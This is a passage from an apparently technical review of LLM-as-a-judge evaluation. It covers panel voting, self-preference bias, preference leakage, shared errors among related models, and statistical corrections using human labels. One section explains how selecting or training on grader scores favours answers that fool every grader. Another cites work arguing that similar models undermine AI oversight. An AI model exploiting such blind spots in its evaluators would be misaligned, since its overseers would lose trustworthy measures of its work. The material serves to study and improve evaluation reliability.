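Simple pooling also failed to significantly outperform the best single judge on rubric scores. Rao and Callison-Burch took the median of their three LLM judges' scores, or the majority on yes-or-no criteria. The pooled scores were not significantly more accurate than the best judge's on any of the nine test sets, and they trailed by 12.8 points on the learner essays. They also repeated 82 of Jev's 84 most confident errors on the graded scales. The comparison favored the best judge because the researchers identified it on the same items.

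A vote cannot produce the right answer if no member gives it. On the essays, Jev and the three LLM judges were all wrong on 64.0% of the labels, so even a perfect rule for choosing among their verdicts would score only 36.0%. On the other six sets with graded scales, all four were wrong on 17% to 32% of the labels, so a perfect rule would score 68% to 83%, while the best single judges scored 54% to 75%. This gap overstates how much a better rule could gain, because four different guesses will often include the right level by chance.

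### Repeated samples from one model

Averaging several scores from the same model is also a kind of panel, but it reduces only the noise. Leaving offsets aside, suppose J models each score an answer m times. If all models are equally noisy, then

error variance = shared + own / J + noise / (J × m)

The shared part comes from item errors that all the models make, and the own part from item errors specific to each model. With invented values of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the variance is:

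| | One sample per model | Eight samples per model |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Eight models | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Using eight models also reduces the effect of each model's own item errors, but the variance cannot fall below the 0.4 they share. The advantage of using different models depends on how large their own errors are, and it can be small, as it was when Popov and colleagues merged lists of translation errors.

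Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, measured how repeated sampling affects grading accuracy on RewardBench 2. Each of its 1,753 items has four answers, one correct, and the grader scores each answer from 1 to 10. The grader is right only if it scores the correct answer higher than all the others. They also tested adding one sentence to the prompt about what matters for that category of question, such as valid reasoning in maths. They fixed these criteria before collecting data. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4.

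| | Accuracy | Ties | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 71.7% | 20.4% | 1.0 |
| One sample, added criterion | 74.7% | 17.4% | 1.1 |
| Eight samples | 81.5% | 4.5% | 5.0 |
| Eight samples, added criterion | 83.6% | 3.2% | 5.3 |

Sampling alone added 9.8 points. The criterion added 3.0 points to a single sample and 2.1 to eight samples, at almost no cost. It added 12.0 points in maths but slightly lowered results on questions with strict formatting rules.

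Ties for first place counted as wrong, so much of the gain from sampling may come from breaking them. If every tie had been between the correct answer and one other, tossing a coin would have raised the single-sample result to 81.9%, slightly above the actual eight-sample result. It would also have raised the eight-sample result to about 83.8%, so in this extreme case sampling would add only about two points. Some ties were probably between wrong answers, where a coin toss cannot help, so the true gain is likely larger. Asking for scores with finer steps might avoid ties with less computation, but Lail and Markham did not try it.

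The highest accuracy in the study, 85.8%, came from Claude Haiku 4.5 with eight samples and the added criterion, at 1.3 times the baseline cost. Lail and Markham report this as a gain of 13.5 points, but they measure it against a single sample from Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the figure includes the effect of changing models. Three samples give about 70% of the gain from sampling. Lail and Markham describe the improvement as "noise control, not new judgment", which fits the formula above.

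### Selecting outputs for high panel scores

The accuracy figures so far describe answers that nobody had selected for their scores. Picking the highest-scoring of many candidates favours answers that the graders overrate, and so does training on the scores. If 3% of wrong answers fool every member of a panel, a batch of 32 wrong answers has a 62% chance of containing at least one such answer, which the panel would then choose unanimously.

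Afrin and Shihab give an upper limit on the average amount by which a panel overrates the candidate it selects. If v is the variance of the error in the panel's average score, K is the number of candidates, and the errors have no unusually long tails, then, apart from any offset shared by all the candidates,

average overrating ≤ √(2v · log K)

Adding graders reduces v, but not below the part due to errors the graders share. If 32 candidates are equally good and a grader's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the candidate that a single grader scores highest will be overrated by 2.07 points on average. With a panel of five graders whose errors correlate at 0.391, as on MNLI, this falls to 1.48 points. It would still be 1.29 points with an unlimited number of such graders. Five graders with independent errors would reduce it to 0.93 points.

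Disagreement among the graders reflects errors that differ between them, which averaging already reduces, but not a shared error that raises all their scores together. Penalising answers on which the graders disagree therefore offers little protection against those that they all overrate.

Afrin and Shihab tested selection on 120 school maths problems, each with 32 candidate answers from a very small language model. Only 44 problems had a correct candidate answer. A panel of five judges selected a correct answer for 12 problems using the plain average, 11 using CARE, and 13 using each of the other weighting rules. The best single judge did so for 9. None of these differences from the plain average is statistically significant.

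The panel of five raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points over the average single judge, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. It also clearly reduced how much the judges overrated the selected answers. However, the panel still missed a correct candidate on 32 of the 44 problems that had one. The evidence for zero-shot graders is indirect because the pool of judges included models from the DeBERTa family, which need training before they can score answers.

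## Graders that share training with the model they grade

Voting does not remove errors that panel members share, and a single grader has a similar weakness if it shares training with the model it grades. The grader may have the same gaps in knowledge as that model, and it may favour the model's style because it resembles its own.

The grader and the graded model can be related in three ways. The grader may have written the answer itself, as when GPT-4 ranks its own replies against those of other chatbots. It may belong to the same family as the graded model, like GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Or its outputs may have helped train the graded model, since developers often use a strong model's answers as cheap training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, use that term for cases where a grader overrates a model because the model learned from the outputs of the grader or a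 close relative.

### Bias or better answers

Self-preference bias is a grader's tendency to favour its own answers more than an outside label justifies. The label can be a human vote, an answer key, as in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), or the judgment of other models, as in *Beyond the Surface* (2025). It is needed because a grader that often chooses its own answers may have written better ones.

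*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena in which one answer was its own.

| | Humans preferred GPT-4's answer | Humans preferred the other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 chose its own answer | 1,852 | 160 | 2,012 |
| GPT-4 chose the other answer | 108 | 118 | 226 |
| Total | 1,960 | 278 | 2,238 |

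GPT-4 chose its own answer in 90% of pairs, and human voters chose GPT-4's answer in 88%. The difference of 52 pairs, or 2.3 percentage points, is probably not due to chance, but it is small.

Wataoka and colleagues report a much larger figure because they measure bias differently:

bias = P(GPT-4 chooses its own answer, when humans did) − P(GPT-4 chooses the other answer, when humans did)

This gives 1,852/1,960 − 118/278 = 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.520, the highest of the eight models they tested. Most of this score comes from how rarely GPT-4 lost. A grader that agreed with the human votes as often as GPT-4 did, and chose GPT-4's answers exactly as often as the humans did, would still score 0.41. Its 268 disagreements would split evenly, 134 each way, and 134 errors are a much larger share of 278 losses than of 1,960 wins.

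*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested for the bias without human ratings. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles and then compared their own summaries with the others. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 applied the same standard, the probability that GPT-4 picks its own summary over GPT-3.5's and the probability that GPT-3.5 picks its own over GPT-4's should add up to 1. The sum was higher than 1 for every pair of models, so at least one model in each pair favoured its own summaries. The sum does not show which model did so, or whether people would have agreed with it.

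### Recognition and familiarity

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those written by people, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on examples from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%, and the versions that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly.

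The researchers acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. In a more direct test, they labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each switched to preferring the summary labelled with its own name. The swap made no clear difference on the other dataset, or for Llama 2 on either.

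Wataoka and colleagues proposed that graders favour text they find familiar, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

Text has low perplexity when a model can easily predict it, as it usually can with its own writing. Four of the six open models in this test favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than human voters did, and the preference was about as strong for other models' answers as for their own. The researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, which had the highest bias score, so they could not test the explanation on it.

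Familiarity does not fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured self-preference among the quarter of outputs that were most predictable to each grader, using a ratio in which 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, but 1.03 on HealthBench. On LiveCodeBench it reached 1.88 for outputs that the grader identified as its own.

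Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, could strengthen a model's preference for familiar text, because it makes the model's own writing more predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through each training stage. As measured by a model from the other family, the trained versions' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr. Yet when the same models picked the better of two stories, training increased their preference for the more predictable one by less than one percentage point. The data do not rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

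Each grader in that study read only the other family's stories, so the result concerns a preference for predictable text, not self-preference. A grader that favours predictable stories may also be right to do so. Nik Khah and Bahreini read eight pairs of Zephyr's stories without knowing which story in each pair was more predictable. They preferred the more predictable story in six of the pairs, partly because some of the less predictable stories contradicted themselves.

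### Twenty models and their own answers

The early experiments covered few models, most of them now obsolete. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 newer ones. Each model answered 100 general questions, and GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers to a question counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, with each pair presented in both orders.

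The bias score is the share of these pairs in which the grader chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline. For the baseline, the researchers designated one of two equally good answers by other models as the target and counted how often the grader chose it both times. The last column of the table shows how often the grader picked the better of two clearly unequal answers.

| Grader | Chose its own | Baseline | Bias | Found the better answer |
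|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 | 82% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +0.035 | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 | 84% |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. The quality of a model's answers had no clear relation to its bias score. Of the 13 models that found the better answer at least 80% of the time, six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four disfavoured them by more than 0.08, and three were closer to neutral. The 13 models' accuracy ranged from 81% to 87% on 100 pairs each, too narrow a range to show whether the most accurate were less biased than the rest.

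The baseline cannot remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, though Yang and colleagues intend it to. It counts each outside pair twice, once with each answer as the target, so a preference that makes one answer win makes the other lose. The baseline is therefore half the share of outside pairs on which the grader gives the same verdict in both orders. A model that writes and prefers long answers would get a positive score even if it favored another model's long answers as much as its own.

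The scores also depend on which answers GPT-5-Chat and Gemini rate as equally good. Three human experts sorted answers into groups of equal quality, and their groups matched the automatic classification on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs. If GPT-5-Chat and Gemini overrate Claude's answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was often right to choose the competitor's answer.

Changing the prompt can reduce the bias. Yang and colleagues asked four of the self-favouring models to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority choice as the verdict. The bias fell by 31.5% on average, though LongCat's fell by 69.9% and the other three models' by an average of less than 20%. Asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

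### Preference leakage

A grader can also favour answers from another model that learned from the grader's outputs. To measure this, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model, the "student", on each "teacher" model's answers. The students then answered the questions in Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the teachers compared the students' answers in pairs.

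For two students, each graded by both teachers, the calculation is:

excess = (win rate from the student's own teacher − mean win rate from both teachers) / mean win rate from both teachers

The leakage score is the average of the two students' excesses. If the students are equally good, a score of 23.6% means each wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher grades and 38% when the other teacher does. Both teachers grade the same answers, so a difference in the students' quality cannot produce the score by itself.

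| Teachers compared | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The measure detects only differences between two graders, so if GPT-4o and Llama overrate the same style, their shared bias cancels out. Their near-zero scores therefore do not show that they grade fairly. Both large effects involve Gemini, whose grading preferences may simply differ from those of the other two.

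Li and colleagues then varied the relation between the grader and the source of the training data, using GPT-4o, Gemini and the Mistral students.

| Source of the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The grader itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the grader's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model in the grader's series | 8.9% |
| A model in a different series from the same company | 2.8% |

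The bias was almost as strong when the data passed through an intermediate model. It was much weaker between models in the same family, though the 2.8% figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, older graders whose verdicts were probably noisier. Noise moves win rates towards 50%, which shrinks the score.

The students seem to pick up the bias mainly from their teachers' writing style. The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when students learned from a teacher's preferences between answers instead of from answers the teacher had written. In a later test, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the students' answers to remove their style.

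The teachers favoured their students' work even though they did no better than guessing when asked to identify it. A small trained classifier, by contrast, could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Telling a grader to ignore its relation to the model it grades is therefore unlikely to help much, and on human-labelled pairs, prompting against the bias did not reduce it.

### Family and character

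Studies of preference between models in the same family find weaker effects. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested graders that read images as well as text. All of them favoured their own outputs, and among the models based on Qwen, nine of the 12 scores that one model gave another showed a preference. If each score were equally likely to fall either way, nine or more would show a preference about 7% of the time, so this is only modest evidence of a family effect.

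Training can also give a model a character, a stable set of dispositions and values, which a grader might reward in other models. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) trained models to have different characters and had them score the same stories. The grader's character changed the scores, but graders favoured stories from their own character or family only slightly. Belonging to the same family did not help a grader recognise the character of the model that wrote a story. The scores in this test depended more on which grader gave them than on how closely the grader was related to the writer.

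### Marking a shared mistake as correct

Related models can inflate each other's scores even without favouritism. If two models have learned the same false claim, one will give it as an answer and the other, relying on what it has learned, will mark it correct.

The effect can be calculated when the grader's own answers serve as the answer key:

inflation = share of questions where both give the same wrong answer − share where only the graded model is right

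In this invented example, a grader answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. When the grader and the model it grades are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 540 | 760 |
| Only the graded model right | 60 | 140 |
| Only the grader right | 260 | 40 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 84 | 36 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 56 | 24 |
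| True accuracy | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy according to the grader | 62.4% | 79.6% |

The weaker model gains points because the grader accepts the mistakes they share, and these outnumber the correct answers it rejects. If the weaker model were closely related to the grader and gave the same wrong answer 80% of the time, its score would rise to 65.2%. The stronger model loses over ten points because the grader rejects its correct answers to questions that the grader itself gets wrong.

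Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found this pattern in real data. They studied the answers of over 350 models to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong option at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions usually have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Using one model's answers as the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as that model, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

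A zero-shot grader reads the answer before judging it, so it may notice an error it would have made itself. It may also accept an error it would have avoided, as GPT-4 did with the price of the books. The inflation probably carries over to prompted graders to some extent, since models on JudgeBench graded answers about as accurately as they solved the problems.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes. It measures similarity with CAPA, which adjusts for accuracy because accurate models often agree even when their errors are unrelated. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues found that graders favour models similar to themselves, so a grader may become less independent as it and the models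 it grades improve.

### A grader from another company

Developers often try to avoid these biases by choosing a grader from another company. This prevents a grader from scoring its own answers and removes most of the similarity that comes from sharing a model family. If preference leakage behaves as it did with Gemini and GPT-4o, a student's win rate could change by over 20 points depending on which teacher graded it.

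Choosing a grader from another company does not guarantee that it is unrelated to the model it grades, because companies rarely disclose all their training data. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two. A developer who used one to check the other would have had almost no protection against shared errors.

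Using a grader from a different company also does little to reduce shared errors in general, as Kohli's panel showed. On HELM, two models of average accuracy gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if they came from different companies and 62% if they came from the same one. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate, the rate was about 13 points higher. The company mattered more on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where the rate was 7 points higher for models from the same company and another 8 points higher if they shared a base architecture.

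A developer can choose a weaker grader to get more independent errors, but a weak grader underrates models with more knowledge than it has. When comparing two companies' models, the developer can instead have each company's model grade all the answers and average the results. If both graders favour their own company's model equally, a model that wins 62% of comparisons under one grader and 38% under the other averages 50%. The average stays biased if only one grader favours its own company's model.

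A grader from another company therefore protects better against favouritism over style than against shared factual errors. Kim and colleagues recommend checking every combination of grader and graded model against known answers, because the inflation varies between combinations.

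## Correcting a grader's errors with a small set of human labels

Checking a grader against human labels shows how often it errs. A user can then correct the grader's average score, even if the grader keeps making the same errors. Epidemiologists do the same with imperfect medical tests. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from the share of people who test positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to language models that grade answers.

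### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a grader passes or fails each answer, and human labels define which answers are good. The grader's sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it fails. The answers it passes include some bad ones:

observed pass rate = true pass rate × sensitivity + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true pass rate gives

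true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and an observed pass rate of 60%, the true rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%. If 500 of 1,000 answers are good, the grader passes 450 of them and 150 of the 500 bad ones, for a total of 600, which matches the observed 60%.

The size and direction of the error depend on the true pass rate of the model being graded. This grader overstates pass rates below 75% and understates those above. Two models with true rates of 50% and 90% would be measured at 60% and 84%, which shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 24. The ratio of the two gaps, 0.6, is the formula's denominator, known as Youden's J. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that passes good and bad answers equally often has a J of 0, and no correction can recover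 the true pass rate from its results.

### The cost of not knowing the error rates

Users have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from labelled answers, which adds uncertainty. Let p be the observed pass rate on n answers, θ the corrected rate, q₁ the sensitivity measured on m₁ good answers, and q₀ the specificity measured on m₀ bad ones. Then

variance of θ = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

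With 1,000 graded answers, the observed pass rate of 60% has a margin of error of 3 points, so its interval excludes the true rate of 50%. With 100 human labels of each kind, the corrected rate is 50% with a margin of 10 points. Grading an unlimited number of answers would only reduce this margin to 9 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of labels. Lee and colleagues simulated this grader 10,000 times at each of 21 true pass rates. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few of the rates tested, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

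They also give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. But the observed rate in that example is 30%, which corrects to zero, so the interval has no lower half. At an observed rate of 60%, an interval of the same width would take about 640 labels. Labelling 384 random answers and ignoring the grader would give an equally narrow interval.

This correction works better than direct labelling only if the grader is accurate enough. When sensitivity and specificity are equal and half the answers are good, both must exceed about 85%. When both are 90%, the correction works better for true pass rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

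### Prediction-powered estimation

The sensitivity and specificity correction uses the labels only to measure error rates, and ignores what they show directly about the pass rate. Prediction-powered estimation, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both kinds of information. The grader scores everything, people label a random sample, and

estimate = average grader score on unlabelled answers + average of (human label − grader score) on labelled answers

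Suppose the grader passes 60% of the unlabelled answers. In the labelled sample, it passes 62% and people pass 51%, so the corrected estimate is 60 − (62 − 51) = 49%. The method also works for scores on a scale. It removes any offset or recurring error from the average, provided the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being evaluated.

A later version gives the grader's scores an adjustable weight. A weight of zero uses only the human labels, so with the best weight the estimate is never less precise than one from those labels alone. If there are many more unlabelled answers than labelled ones, the method reduces the number of human labels needed for a given precision by a fraction approximately equal to the squared correlation between grader scores and human labels.

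The table applies each method to the earlier example, with 200 labels and an unlimited number of graded answers.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Raw grader score | almost none, but 10 points too high |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | ±8.9 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered, full weight | ±6.0 points |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | ±5.5 points |

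The squared correlation here is 0.375, so 125 labels combined with the grader are as informative as 200 labels alone.

One advantage of the older correction, which uses the grader's sensitivity and specificity, is that it still works with labels reused from an earlier model, as long as the grader's error rates haven't changed. Suppose the earlier model's true pass rate was 75%. On that model the grader's errors cancel exactly, so the average human-minus-grader difference is zero and the prediction-powered estimate for the new model stays at 60%. The older correction still gives 50%.

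### Savings in translation

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, from August 2026, applied prediction-powered estimation to six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024 to measure the difference in quality between two translation systems. The saving in human annotation therefore depends on how well differences in metric scores track differences in human scores on the same segment. The table shows the share of annotation saved, averaged over all pairs of systems. BLEU, the oldest metric listed, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation.

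| Metric | Type | English–German, 2022 | English–Chinese, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best MetricX version | trained | 15.5% | 11.5% |
| COMET | trained | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| CometKiwi | trained | 10.1% | 18.6% |
| YiSi-1 | untrained | 3.8% | 12.3% |
| GEMBA-MQM | prompted | not included | 9.0% |
| BLEU | untrained | 1.3% | 0.3% |

Even the best metric would only reduce the number of human annotations needed from 1,000 to about 814. GEMBA-MQM ranked 17th of 34 metrics for savings on English–Chinese, although it ranked eighth at ordering whole systems, as measured by soft pairwise accuracy. Averaging hides a metric's errors on single segments, but those errors determine how many human labels it can replace.

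A prompted grader was still useful when combined with human labels. The 95% intervals computed from GEMBA's scores alone contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals, which use both GEMBA's scores and human scores, contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human scores alone.

Very small labelled samples are risky, however. In simulations with 20 labels, the standard prediction-powered test indicated a difference between equally good systems in up to 12.3% of cases, rather than the intended 5%. A permutation test, which compares the result with the results of random sign changes, stayed close to 5%.

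### Why a grader may save at most half the labels

A better estimation method could not raise these savings much. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that with pass-or-fail scores and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method can beat prediction-powered estimation with the best weight. If ρ is the correlation between grader and human scores, adding the grader's scores can make an estimate at most as precise as one from 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as many human labels alone.

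They then consider a grader that is no more capable than the model it grades. They take this to mean that the grader agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are right. Under this condition ρ² is at most 0.5, so a developer would still need at least half as many human labels as without the grader.

The reason is that such a grader makes at least as many mistakes as there are wrong answers to find. Take a model that answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and a grader that misjudges 100 of the answers. The value of 200 labels depends on where those mistakes fall:

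| The grader's 100 mistakes | ρ² | 200 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| It passes all 100 wrong answers | 0 | 200 |
| It passes 50 wrong answers and fails 50 right ones | 0.20 | 249 |
| It fails 100 right answers | 0.44 | 360 |

In the first row the grader passes everything, so it agrees with the labels 90% of the time but provides no information. In the last row it catches every wrong answer, but half the answers it marks wrong are correct.

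Dorner and colleagues found similar limits in practice. On MMLU, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, the gain from using GPT-4 as the grader stayed below two for every model. Using a grader's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the gain, but not above two for models at least as strong as the grader.

The factor-of-two limit does not apply when grading is much easier than answering. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum gain is a factor of four. A scorer trained on plentiful data for the task could also exceed the limit. Zero-shot graders have less room to do so on problems about as hard to grade as to solve, like those in JudgeBench.

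### Error rates from another model's outputs

Labelling one model's answers and reusing the measured error rates for other models would save a lot of work, but it assumes that the grader's error rates on good and bad answers are the same whichever model wrote them. This could easily be false if the grader is related to one of the models. Offsets on rubric scores also vary between tasks.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested the assumption on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Mistral Large graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

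| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw grader scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction with shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction with separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

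In biology, the grader could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Fiedler describes the result with shared error rates as a sign reversal, but the raw scores already favoured the wrong model. Sharing error rates can't change which model is ahead, because the specificity terms cancel:

corrected difference = raw difference / J

The shared correction made the error larger because it divided −12.7 by Qwen's J, about 0.38. In maths, the two J values were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that could be due to chance, but the shared correction still showed a clear lead for Qwen when the two models were almost equal.

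Prediction-powered estimation with separate labels did best, but it overstated Gemma's lead in biology by ten points. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. This check requires labels for every model, which removes much of the saving from sharing them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another estimator that uses the grader's true and false positive rates, with a version that lets these rates vary across kinds of output.

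### Single verdicts and the best of several answers

A corrected average doesn't identify the grader's mistakes. In the first example, the correction implies that 150 of the 600 passed answers are bad, but a user can't tell which ones. Applying the same correction to every score also leaves the answers in the same order, so it can't help choose the best of several.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how well a grader picks the best of several answers. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer it scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect grader would give.

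Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. A grader that recognises which prompts tend to get poor answers will therefore correlate fairly well with the reference scores overall, but this doesn't help it choose among answers to the same prompt. The reference scores came with the dataset, and Landesberg does not explain how they were produced, so they may not be human ratings.

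Ties were another obstacle, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two thirds of comparisons. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare the answers directly reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. The gains were less consistent in a stricter test with four answers per prompt.

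*Time to REFLECT* (2026) found a similar weakness in graders of AI research agents. The graders were less accurate at picking out a verified piece of work when it appeared with four to seven flawed alternatives than when it appeared with one. Some drop is expected, because there are more flawed alternatives that a grader could overrate.
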